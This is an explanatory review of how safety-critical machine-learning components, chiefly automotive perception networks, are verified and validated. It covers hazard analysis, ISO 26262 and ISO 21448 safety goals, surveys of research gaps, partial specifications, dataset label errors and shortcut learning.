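# Verification and Validation of Safety-Critical Machine-Learning Components, and How Their Metrics Relate to System Safety

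## Hazards, safety requirements and learned components

Engineers verify and validate a safety-critical machine-learning component to show that it is fit for a job on which people's lives depend. A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure people or cause serious damage, as with a flight control system, a ventilator or the brakes of a train. A machine-learning component, or learned component, is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers now build such components into cars, aircraft and medical imaging equipment, often for perception tasks such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image, where older methods do far worse.

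Safety engineers are used to very low accident rates. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, according to the U.S. National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. The methods used to achieve such rates are older than deep learning and have their own vocabulary.

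In a self-driving car, a camera films the road, a neural network marks the vehicles and pedestrians in each image and estimates their distance, a planning program determines whether to brake, and the brakes carry out the command. The car may need to brake for a vehicle standing still in the lane ahead or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm means injury to people or damage to their health. The National Academies committee also counts damage to property and the environment. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, points out that under ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in cars, a wrecked car does not count as harm if nobody is hurt.

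A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm. For the car, the simplest example is braking too late with a stopped vehicle ahead. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, describe this hazard using two distances. The car needs a distance b to stop, and it should start braking at a somewhat greater distance c. While the gap shrinks from c to b, the perception system produces several distance estimates, and any estimate below c triggers the brakes. If all of them are above c, the gap falls below b and the car can no longer stop in time, however well the network performs afterwards. Engineers distinguish the hazard from the harm because the stopped vehicle might still pull away at the last moment.

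Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so a rare reactor meltdown and a common car crash can be compared on one scale. No system has zero risk. Engineers call a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level society accepts in a given context. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between airline and military service.

The usual safety benchmark for automated cars is the human driver. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks elsewhere. It illustrates the method with numbers chosen for clarity more than realism. If a billion hours of manual driving led to 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths, the human rate of fatal injury would be 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the automated car's rate would have to be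 lower by some safety factor.

### From a hazard to a safety goal

A hazard analysis starts with the whole vehicle. Engineers list the situations in which the car will operate, identify how it could behave incorrectly in each, and estimate the consequences. They leave causes aside at this stage because the harm from a crash is the same whether a broken wire or a poor camera image led to it.

One such pair in the BMW example is a vehicle at rest partly across the lane and a car that drives on regardless. The resulting rate of fatal injury is a product of four numbers:

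rate of fatal injury = encounters per hour × P(no reaction) × P(collision) × P(death)

In the example, fleet data show one encounter every 50 hours, or 0.02 per hour. The blocking vehicle will not move, so a car that does not react is certain to hit it. Accident statistics suggest that one such collision in ten is fatal, so a car that never reacted would cause a fatal collision about once every 500 hours. The analysts allow 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour from this situation, a tenth of the total human rate, which limits the probability of not reacting to 5 × 10⁻⁷. This turns "The car may hit a stopped vehicle" into a safety goal, which is a requirement on the whole system with a tolerable rate. The goal is that the car shall avoid the collision in all but one of every two million encounters.

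Engineers have no broadly accepted way to measure software reliability statistically, so they also give the safety goal an integrity level, which sets how rigorous the development must be. In ISO 26262 the level depends on the severity of the injury (S0 to S3), the exposure to the situation (E0 to E4) and how hard it would be for an average driver to avert the harm (C0 to C3). Schildbach adds the three digits to find the level. A sum of 10 means level D, the strictest, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower sum, or a zero in any category, requires only ordinary quality management. The stopped vehicle gets S3, E2 and, because the driver is not watching, C3, which adds up to 8 and means level B. Other industries use a scale from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with traffic lights as an example of SIL 1 and fly-by-wire flight controls as an example of SIL 4. All these levels prescribe working methods,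 so a team can follow every step for level B without knowing whether its car misses one vehicle in two million or one in two thousand.

Braking hard for a vehicle that is not there is also a hazard, because the driver behind may run into the car. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, discuss an example from ISO 21448, a companion standard about performance limits, in which needless braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. The limit is based on the average distance driven between those collisions, which is the distance all vehicles drive in a year divided by the number of collisions that year. The detector therefore has to meet limits on both missed vehicles and false alarms, and tuning it to report more doubtful shapes as vehicles will reduce missed vehicles but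 increase false alarms.

A safety goal applies to the whole car, but different teams build the camera, the network, the planner and the brakes, and each team needs its own numerical target. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) shows how to derive such a target for collisions with pedestrians. It allows one impact below 10 km/h in 100,000 hours and one above 40 km/h in a billion hours. It assumes that, on urban roads at 50 km/h, a pedestrian appears in the road once in 1,000 hours. The car may therefore have a low-speed impact in at most 1,000/100,000, or 1 percent, of these encounters.

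Each part of the system may break its requirement with some small probability, and these probabilities must add up to no more than that 1 percent. Sensing must estimate the position of any pedestrian within range to within a fixed tolerance. The planner must request full braking while it is still possible to stop in time. The brakes must deliver the requested deceleration, also within a tolerance. An engineer might allow 0.1 percent for the camera, 0.7 percent for the network, 0.1 percent for the planner and 0.1 percent for the brakes. Krook and colleagues chose their shares arbitrarily, since only the sum matters to the argument. Adding the probabilities is safe even when failures coincide, because any overlap makes the true total smaller.

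For the stopped vehicle, the limit of one miss in two million is so strict that Werling and colleagues use redundancy. Radar, camera and lidar (a laser scanner) each feed a separate tracking network, and the car makes an emergency stop when two of the three networks call for it. A single network may then miss far more often than the car as a whole, provided the networks seldom miss the same vehicle. The experts in the example place the main uncertainty in the tracking and add an allowance for brake delay. They assume that the voting logic, being simple, works as specified, so meeting the safety goal depends mostly on the learned components.

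### Verification, validation and the V-model

Verification shows that a system or component meets its stated requirements. Validation shows that those requirements, and what engineers built to meet them, serve the intended purpose in real use.

A component can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose a detector is required to report every stopped vehicle at a distance of 30 metres or more, and does so in every test. At 60 km/h on a dry road, with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared and half a second of delay, the car stops in about 26 metres. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 36 metres. The detector meets its requirement, but the car hits the vehicle because the 30-metre distance was chosen for a dry road. More tests against the same requirement would not reveal the problem. Werling and colleagues mention a similar gap at the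 level of the whole car, where driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction under ISO 26262 if the product description leaves out potholes.

Safety engineers traditionally follow the V-model, a process named after the shape of its diagram. They start down the left arm by defining what the product is for, deriving safety goals, and refining these into requirements for subsystems and then for individual hardware and software parts. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that each requirement inherits the integrity level of its safety goal. Engineers build the parts at the point of the V, then move up the right arm by testing each part against its own requirement, then the subsystems, and finally the whole car against the safety goals. This layout helps them find mistakes early, when corrections are cheap.

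All of this assumes that each part on the left arm has a written requirement that someone can test it against on the right. Such a requirement is easy to write for a brake actuator, which must produce a given deceleration within a given number of milliseconds. The National Academies committee observes that, for a learned component, a set of training examples replaces the written specification.

### Training data, test data and operating conditions

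To train a detector, people collect images, draw a box around each vehicle and pedestrian, and label the boxes. The network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training program runs the calculation on an image, compares the resulting boxes with the human ones, computes a measure of the error (the loss), and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the loss. The program repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. The loss rarely reaches zero, and even a network with zero loss on its training images may err on new ones. Engineers therefore keep some labelled images, the test data, out of training and use them to evaluate the finished network.

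Machine-learning practitioners usually have one more collection, called the validation set, which they use during development to compare versions of the network, choose settings and decide when to stop training. A machine-learning engineer who says "we validated the model" may therefore mean that the team tuned it on held-out images, while a safety engineer will take this to mean that somebody has shown the car to be fit for real roads.

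A test result also means little unless engineers state where the car will drive. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which they design the system. In the BMW example, it covers traffic jams on German motorways at up to 60 km/h, by day, by night and in tunnels, and excludes rain and construction sites. When conditions fall outside the ODD, the driver has to take over. If the driver does not, the car comes to a controlled stop in its lane. A narrow ODD can remove some hazards entirely. The wet-road collision above should not happen if the car hands over to the driver in rain, provided its sensors detect the rain and the road has dried before the system switches on again.

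Distribution shift is a difference between the data that engineers used for training and testing and the data that the network meets in use. The National Academies committee lists three causes:

- The training data may leave out part of the ODD, such as the tunnels.
- Some of the data may come from simulation, because dangerous situations are hard to record, and simulated vehicles do not look quite like real ones.
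- The mix of situations may change. Training tends to buy a low overall error rate with worse performance on rare cases, so errors increase when rare cases become common. The committee's example is a medical imaging system that moves from a university hospital to one with a very different mix of patients.

A detector's error rate can rise when the mix of objects on the road changes, even if no new kind of object appears. If the detector is poor at detecting lorries parked at an angle, and a new depot brings more of them, it will miss more vehicles, even though every one of those lorries is within the ODD and resembles something in the training data.

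### Faults, bugs and insufficient outputs

When the car fails to brake for the stopped vehicle, the cause may be a random hardware fault, such as a flipped bit in memory or a logic gate stuck at one value. Engineers can estimate the rates of such faults, which they measure in fit, where 1 fit is one fault in a billion hours. Schildbach gives 10 fit as the permissible value at level D. A second copy of the hardware helps because the two copies seldom fail at once.

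A programming error, by contrast, is systematic, so the same conditions produce the same failure in every car with that software. Extra copies of the software help little, and even versions written by independent teams are likely to contain the same errors. Engineers rely on a disciplined development process instead, and programmers can correct a bug once someone finds it.

A car can also fail to detect a vehicle when its hardware has no fault and its software works exactly as built. The camera delivers a clean image and the network does every multiplication correctly, but the output contains no vehicle. ISO 21448 calls this kind of technical limit a performance insufficiency. The circumstance that turns it into hazardous behaviour, such as a low sun behind a white trailer, is called a triggering condition (*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). According to the *White Paper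 Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the standard grew out of a revision of ISO 26262, when it became clear that equipment limits could violate a safety goal without any vehicle system failing.

A learned component typically fails by producing insufficient output. As with a bug, the same image will normally produce the same miss again, but there is no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining that fixes one miss may introduce another. These failures also have a rate, as hardware faults do, but the rate depends on how often the triggering conditions occur on the road, so nobody can determine it from the component alone.

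Some cases fit both categories. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside, which is both a hardware fault and an environmental limit. Engineers also disagree about how much the distinction should affect their work. ISO 21448 treats insufficiencies separately from faults on the grounds that they need different measures. Werling and colleagues respond that in a car without an attentive driver, almost any dangerous behaviour can have either cause, and that the two-out-of-three vote protects against both. This is a reasonable argument about design, but the available evidence differs. An engineer can look up a memory chip's failure rate in a database, but no such database exists for how often a network overlooks a stopped vehicle.

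## What reviews of the research have found

Researchers often call the verification of learned components immature. According to *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the assurance that AI needs in safety-critical systems is "still not in place". *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the car industry, which has no standard procedure for arguing that AI-based perception is safe. Nobody can confirm or refute such a verdict without first saying what a mature field would have. Six marks of maturity seem a reasonable test:

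- Engineers agree on how to state a component's requirements, so that a test can fail it.
- Verification methods work on networks of the size that companies deploy.
- Studies have shown that a better component score goes with fewer dangerous outcomes in the whole system.
- Independent groups have repeated important results on shared benchmarks, which are public tasks or datasets that everyone reports on.
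- Standards contain acceptance criteria that an assessor can measure.
- Systems have been in service long enough for engineers to compare predicted failure rates with real ones.

Commercial jets clearly have such a service record. The reviews published since 2018 provide good information about some of these marks in learned components and almost none about others.

### The literature up to 2020

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) combines a literature review, a questionnaire and six workshops for the Swedish car industry. The team began with 14 papers and followed references and citations until they had 64. Of these, 29 date from 2002 to 2007 and are mostly about neural networks in adaptive flight controllers, and 25 date from 2013 to 2016 and are mostly about cars. The team sorted the problems raised in the papers into seven categories and checked which categories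 the proposed solutions addressed. No solution addressed how to specify requirements or how to integrate learned components with conventional ones.

An empty category could be an accident in a sample of only 64 papers, but the same gap came up in the workshops. Participants asked which accuracy metric belongs in a network's requirements, what complete test coverage would mean for a network, and whether a misclassification could count as a hardware failure with a permitted rate. They found no clear answers in ISO 26262. Borg and colleagues concluded that the industry would probably need new standards, because updating ISO 26262 would not be enough.

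The researchers surveyed people in safety-critical industries in the summer of 2017, and 49 replied. Of these, 29 said their organisation found the verification and validation of machine-learning features particularly difficult, and 10 thought their organisation was well prepared. The researchers recruited through their own network and LinkedIn, and no respondent claimed to be a machine-learning expert. The answers therefore show how safety engineers saw the problem at the time, but they are weaker evidence of what machine-learning specialists could already do.

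Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) searched much more widely for *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, narrowing 13,464 search results from January 2015 to September 2020 to 217 papers. Only 14 of these proposed a way to certify a system directly, by taking it through something like a full set of safety requirements. Most of the others addressed one general problem, such as making a network less sensitive to disturbed inputs.

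The experiments in these papers were often small. The usual datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels) and CIFAR (colour pictures of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels). Driving datasets were also used, usually with images of about 256 by 256 pixels, which is 84 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit. A method that works on MNIST may not finish in a reasonable time on a driving scene. Outside computer vision, the most common test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It is a real safety problem, but researchers chose it partly because it is simple enough to analyse.

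Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, suspected that researchers were putting more work into using machine learning in safety-critical systems than into checking whether the results were safe. To test this, they surveyed papers from 16 journals and conferences from 2015 to 2020 and found 140 relevant ones. Of these, 38 used machine learning in the design of safety-critical systems, 36 studied the safety of systems with learned components, and 74 used machine learning as a tool for safety analysis, with some papers counted in two groups.

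Askarpour and colleagues were surprised that the two counts, 38 and 36, were so close. They suspected that many papers about cars never mention safety in the title, so they searched two vehicle and transport conferences for machine-learning terms alone. One had published nothing in six years on the safety of systems with learned components, and the other a couple of papers. They concluded that their suspicion would have been correct before 2020 and still was in the car field. However, their counts measure attention, and a field can publish many papers without agreeing on how to write a requirement.

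### Evaluating the component or the system

The National Academies committee diagnoses the problems with testing and metrics in the most detail. It distinguishes learner-centric evaluation, which assesses the trained model, from application-centric evaluation, which assesses the whole system in its intended setting. For the car approaching a stopped vehicle, a learner-centric test measures the share of vehicles the detector finds in labelled images. An application-centric test measures how often the car, with that detector, its planner and its brakes, fails to stop on the roads it was designed for.

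The best image classifier the committee cites is right on 97.0 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a large public benchmark, but a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹. Existing machine-learning methods cannot close that gap alone, so engineers have to add safeguards, such as the radar and lidar in the BMW example. The second kind of test matters, the committee explains, because a test of the network alone leaves these safeguards out.

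Yet the committee found little in the academic literature, standards or engineering practice about evaluating learned components after development, when engineers integrate them into a system and put it into operation. It calls application-centric evaluation "largely a green field". It also separates three qualities that an evaluation should cover:

- Reliability is good performance in expected conditions, such as a dry motorway by day.
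- Robustness is good performance when conditions drift somewhat from the training data, as they might under a low sun.
- Resilience is the ability to cope with or recover from something nobody predicted, such as a boat that has fallen off its trailer.

Machine-learning researchers have worked mainly on the reliability of components and, more recently, on their robustness. They have largely not addressed resilience. If each of these three qualities needs evidence for both the component and the system, there is almost no evidence for four of the six combinations.

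The committee lists ten research gaps, and the last three concern testing. Gap 8 is about formal verification, which proves mathematically that a network has some property. The leading tools compete on small image datasets, and the committee says they are "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models. Larger proofs would solve only part of the problem, because many existing proofs cover simple changes to an image, and a change in the weather is often too complicated to describe that way. Gap 9 is the lack of application-centric methods for testing reliability, robustness and resilience throughout a system's life.

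In Gap 10, the committee wants metrics for specific operating scenarios and tasks, because general performance scores are usually not enough to evaluate safety. One reason is that engineers often cannot tell which part of the data or training caused a good or bad score, so they cannot trace a system failure back to it. Another is that a network may not detect when it has left its operational design domain, and scores from inside the domain are then a poor guide to how the system will behave outside it.

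These conclusions are a committee's expert judgement of the field at the end of 2024, not a systematic count like that of Tambon and colleagues. Other specialists had reached a similar view at a seminar that April. In the seminar report, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues call a "safety metric for ML" a contradiction, because safety is a property of the system. They recommend performance metrics for components, each tied to a particular requirement, but acknowledge that there is no systematic method yet for deriving these metrics from the safety of the whole vehicle.

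### What engineers reported in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have asked engineers directly. For *From Research to Practice* (2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues worked with 21 practitioners at a long-established carmaker. Four of them proposed 12 open questions about testing automated driving, and a panel of five rated these from 1 to 5. The two top-rated questions, each averaging 4.4, concerned end-to-end systems, in which learned software handles the whole path from sensor data to driving commands. The practitioners wanted to know how this design changes verification and validation, and how to argue that the testing is complete.

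The researchers then searched the literature for answers. Of 1,389 papers, 17 were relevant, and 16 of those were about generating dangerous scenarios for tests. Only one dealt with completeness. The search was quick and covered only end-to-end driving, so it probably missed useful work on other designs. Even so, the papers it found mostly did not address the company's question of when it could stop testing.

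Other companies have the same difficulty. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine experts at nine companies in six countries. None described a fixed sequence of tests that applies to every system. Teams choose a mixture of simulation, test tracks and public roads for each function, and look at collisions, scenario coverage, human interventions and comfort. They still struggle to tell when the evidence is convincing enough. Seven of the nine experts came from the researchers' own contacts, so the interviews cannot show how common each practice is.

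Requirements also go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers between March and June 2025. Interviewees described perception systems that change with each new sensor or retrained model, faster than their requirements documents are updated. A team might add a function to predict where pedestrians will walk but not specify how accurate the predictions must be, so no test will check their accuracy. Teams would therefore need to revise requirements with every new model, as well as agree on how to write them.

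Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) report in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* on a five-day workshop held in June 2024 with 30 participants. The participants saw a need for new languages to specify what a perception component should do. They also had no settled way to combine a proof about one part, a simulation of another and a field test of the whole into a single argument. They note that most deployed autonomous systems work only within tight limits on their surroundings, their functions or the people they meet.

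The workshop used 11 case studies, but machine learning was "not central" in 8 of them, so its findings are better evidence about autonomous systems in general than about learned components. The most relevant case is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable. Engineers verified the neural networks that interpret its sonar images and parts of the complete control loop. They still lack a good way to handle uncertain currents and the vehicle's partial view of its surroundings.

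### Why the gaps persist

The National Academies committee attributes much of the problem to differences in methods, standards and culture between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers. Machine-learning researchers do not usually write formal specifications or analyse how each part might fail, while safety engineers expect components whose behaviour they can trace and interpret. The two groups also use words such as "validation" differently. Borg and colleagues add researchers' motives to the explanation, because an impressive new application brings a researcher more fame than an improvement to engineering practice.

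*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) also describes a conflict between working methods in aviation, where standards expect a documented sequence of phases but machine-learning teams repeatedly change the data and retrain. Even specialists in reliable autonomy are divided by field. Farrell and Luckcuck led their workshop partly to introduce formal-methods researchers, who often lack industrial-scale examples, to robotics researchers, who often do not know the latest formal methods.

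Researchers also lack suitable public data. The National Academies committee would like benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each, but few exist. With such a benchmark, a research team would have to keep the risk below a set limit for many different mixes of scenarios. Ordinary benchmarks count errors without reference to harm, so missing a stopped vehicle in the lane counts the same as missing one parked safely across the street. Research teams still have good reason to choose MNIST, because it lets them publish comparable results with limited resources.

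Companies have more realistic data but seldom share it. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, they treat training data as a competitive advantage, which makes it harder for others to evaluate their models. Information about working practices is scarce for similar reasons. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) analysed 110 responses to an anonymous survey about these practices, but the responses date from 2019, before several of the relevant guidelines appeared. This secrecy makes it harder to judge whether the field is immature, because a company may have solved some of these problems internally without the knowledge of reviewers who rely on published papers.

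### The case that the field is maturing quickly

The reviews give good evidence of progress. Tambon and colleagues found that the number of papers generally rose each year, and that 40 percent came from companies or their collaborations with universities. Standards have also begun to cover neural networks. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska et al. (2026) checked which standards address five known weaknesses of these networks, including poor generalisation to new inputs. They found that ISO 26262 addresses none of the five, but that ISO 21448 and several newer documents, including ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, address generalisation.

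A standard can cover a weakness without setting a measurable acceptance criterion for it. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 specifies what developers must achieve but not how they should verify and quantify it. An assessor can therefore confirm that a company has considered generalisation, but has no numerical requirement to hold it to.

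The strongest argument for maturity is that commercial robotaxis already carry passengers in the United States and China. A long enough record of safe driving could justify confidence in a vehicle even without a good specification of its perception network. But none of these reviews analyses the robotaxis' record. Such a record would also apply most directly to the software version that produced it, and the software is updated frequently. Practitioners at the carmaker gave a fairly high rating, 3.8 out of 5, to the question of how to reuse safety evidence after frequent updates.

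The reviews therefore give the strongest evidence of immaturity in requirements, the scaling of formal proofs and the acceptance criteria in standards. They give much less evidence about replication. Shared benchmarks exist, but Tambon and colleagues, who recorded each paper's approach, limitations and datasets, did not record whether another group had repeated the result. None of the reviews was designed to collect experiments on whether a detector with a better score causes fewer collisions, although several recommend metrics for which this would be true.

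## Why learned components lack a specification

Requirements for learned components are hard to write for the same reason that engineers use machine learning at all. A specification is a statement of what a component must output for every input it may receive. A programmer can turn one into code. Nobody has managed to write one for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, so engineers train a network on examples instead. The consequence for verification follows in five steps:

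1. To verify a component, engineers compare its behaviour with a specification.
2. Nobody can define, in terms of pixels, what a pedestrian is.
3. Training and test data therefore stand in for the specification.
4. The data are finite and leave out part of the operational design domain (ODD).
5. So passing the test does not verify the network over its ODD.

The conclusion is right for most perception networks, but the claim about pixels needs qualifying because engineers can specify a good deal about pedestrians even if they cannot define what a pedestrian is.

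### What engineers lose

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assess which requirements in the software part of ISO 26262 still make sense for a learned component. They cite evidence that rules alone cannot capture a human category such as "pedestrian", and that people also need examples.

The standard lists 83 software methods. Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of its verification methods and of its testing methods would still apply without a specification or without a readable implementation, counting highly recommended methods twice. Without a specification, about half of each group still applies, even if people can understand the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97 percent of the testing methods still apply, but only 26 percent of the verification methods, many of which involve someone inspecting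 the code. A neural network for perception usually has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation, so it loses more methods than in either case. The calculation doesn't measure how many faults the lost methods would have caught.

A training set gives the right answer only for the images in it. Testers of ordinary software also try only a finite number of inputs, but they can use the specification to determine the right answer for any other input, and a reviewer can compare the code with the specification.

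Krook and colleagues require sensing to estimate the position of any pedestrian within a fixed tolerance. This is not a specification for the network, because it describes positions on the road and the network receives only pixels. To check the requirement on a given image, someone has to know where the pedestrian really was, and no formula extracts that from the image. A person with a labelling tool, or a second sensor, has to provide the position for each image.

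### Components that do have a specification

Some learned components do have a specification. If a network compresses a known table, as some aircraft collision-avoidance networks do, the table is its specification. If a network imitates a known controller, engineers can compare its commands with the controller's. The inputs in these cases are usually a few physical quantities, such as distance and closing speed, so engineers don't have to define a concept like "pedestrian".

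Salay and Czarnecki suggest that engineers should not use machine learning for a safety requirement they can specify completely and program acceptably. In their example, "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" does not meet both conditions, but "detect obstacles within 10 meters" does, because radar or lidar with conventional signal processing can detect obstacles. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids pedestrians. Detecting obstacles is not enough, however, if the car must choose which of two obstacles to hit. The stricter obstacle requirement may also cause needless braking, itself a hazard, because a drifting plastic bag can count as an obstacle.

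### Partial specifications

Where a complete specification is impossible, Salay and Czarnecki want engineers to write the strongest partial one they can. A partial specification is a constraint that the component must satisfy on every input, although it does not settle every answer. They describe several kinds:

- A sufficient condition identifies definite pedestrians, such as any standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected. It is not a definition, because it leaves out a person in a wheelchair.
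- A necessary condition rules objects out. Anything eight feet tall or more is very unlikely to be a pedestrian.
- An invariant is a change to the image that must not change the answer, such as added snow. If F is the network and g the change, then F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I.
- An equivariant is a change to the image that must produce a matching change g′ in the output, so F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)). If the whole picture moves ten pixels to the right, the box around the pedestrian must move with it.
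- Context and statistics also help. A figure in a shop window may be a mannequin, and the heights of pedestrians in a large dataset should follow a known distribution.

Engineers can add limits on motion. A fast runner covers about a metre in the tenth of a second between two video frames, so an output that shows a pedestrian moving twenty metres in that time is an error.

Such constraints apply even to images that nobody has collected, which is their main advantage over a dataset. Engineers can use them to generate test images, guide training, check the trained network and monitor its output on the road.

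But a detector that never reports anyone would satisfy every invariant, break no height limit and be perfectly consistent over time. Of the constraints above, only the sufficient condition would clearly expose it, and that condition is very hard to check because it describes a pedestrian in terms of legs, arms, a torso and a head, which nobody can define in pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest describing the body as a jointed wire frame that software can fit to an image, although developers still have to train such a model partly from examples.

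### Human perception as the reference

People can recognise a pedestrian without a definition, so a requirement can refer to human performance instead. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to recognising cars in pictures. Its principle is that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either.

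The researchers used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to select eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, brightness and noise. They needed a common scale because the same increase in brightness can spoil a bright picture and improve a dark one. Their measure of visual change, Δv, is 0 if people cannot see the change or if the change improves the picture. Otherwise, Δv is 1 minus a standard score for how much visual information remains.

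About 2,000 online participants saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and answered "car" or "not car". For each kind of change, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures and collected five answers per picture. They sorted the pairs by Δv and looked for the point at which human accuracy fell significantly below its level on the originals. For frost this point was 0.84, so a network must be at least as accurate on frosted pictures with Δv up to 0.84 as on the originals. A second type of requirement is that the network's answers stay the same, which can be checked without labels.

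Hu and colleagues tested 13 trained classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. Some shortfalls were small. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, lost about half a percentage point of accuracy under noise, but a network for small, low-resolution pictures fell from 99.4 to 91.3 percent under changes in contrast. The requirements seem achievable, because several classifiers met the consistency target on average, though not by enough to reach 95 percent confidence.

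The thresholds apply only to one task and one type of image. For the low-resolution pictures, the frost threshold was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A more serious limit is that the requirements restrict how much a network's performance may deteriorate, not how often it may be wrong. In one of the paper's illustrations, a classifier meets the accuracy requirement because it is right on a third of the originals and a third of the altered pictures. A network that misses a stopped vehicle in both clear weather and frost also shows no deterioration. Engineers still need a requirement for the clear pictures, and for that they have to go back to labelled data.

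### Test data as the specification

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, accept that data must replace a specification and want engineers to design the data accordingly. Training and test data usually come from the same pool of images, so they resemble each other, but nobody knows how closely either resembles real road scenes. The paper proposes treating the test data as the requirements specification, which the developer and client agree on at the start. The training data then become the design specification, which the developer builds to meet those requirements.

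In one example, the test data consist of 40 percent fine days, 30 percent fine nights, 20 percent rainy days and 10 percent rainy nights. Each condition has its own performance requirements. By day the network must recognise 90 percent of pedestrians and 80 percent of vehicles, because pedestrians have priority then. By night it must recognise 85 percent of both. This improves on a random split because the client can reject a network that does well overall but badly at night. The percentages are illustrative, and a team would have to derive real ones from a hazard.

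The National Academies committee wants designers to specify how much training data a component needs and how the data must vary, for instance in the size, colour and speed of other vehicles. It suggests that several teams write these requirements independently, since agreement between the teams would be a sign that the requirements are valid.

A dataset can serve as a specification only if its labels are correct. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong, on average, across ten popular test sets. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four well-known datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object. In KITTI, a collection of street scenes, the number of labelled objects rose by 60 percent, from 39,597 to 63,348. Much of this increase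 is due to convention, because KITTI's creators had marked some regions as "don't care" and left the objects there unlabelled. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed, 961 were missing, equal to 2.4 percent of the original number of labelled objects.

Both studies found that correcting the labels left the ranking of models largely unchanged, so flawed labels can still show which of two detectors is better, but they cannot support a claim about a very low error rate. If the labels omit a pedestrian, a detector that misses the same pedestrian is not penalised, and one that finds the pedestrian is marked as raising a false alarm. With 2.4 percent of objects unlabelled, a detector could have a perfect score and still miss about one object in forty, whereas the safety goal in the BMW example allows the whole car one failure in two million encounters. Automatic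 searches for wrong labels help only partly. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), even the best methods missed up to 66 percent of the errors in KITTI's pedestrian labels.

Correct labels may still leave out what matters for safety. When the team relabelled KITTI's pedestrians, they considered whether each object was human and what the person was doing, and counted only people who were standing, walking or running. By that definition, someone lying in the road is not a pedestrian, but the car must still stop for them. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, found similar uncertainty when they interviewed 20 specialists about labelling for automated driving. Guidelines sometimes left it unclear whether a construction worker is a pedestrian, and one interviewee said that annotators do not always understand why they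 are labelling something. A network trained on such labels may reproduce the annotators' guesses.

Even perfect labels cover only the situations in the collected data. The National Academies committee explains that safety in all other situations depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should produce an output between their labels. This assumption is plausible for a car in a slightly different shade of grey, but it helps little with a boat lying in the lane, because the boat is not between any two ordinary vehicles.

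### Shortcut learning

A network can also match correct labels for the wrong reason. It has learned a shortcut if it relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data but not when the network is in use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning.

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, repeats an example of a network that learns to drive by imitating people. Its input images show the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. Its training error is low, and it will also do well on test data from the same drives, because the light is on in nearly every frame in which the driver is braking. When the network drives alone, the light stays off until something applies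 the brake, so the network does not start braking for a stopped vehicle. A network trained with the dashboard covered cannot make this mistake, even though it has less information.

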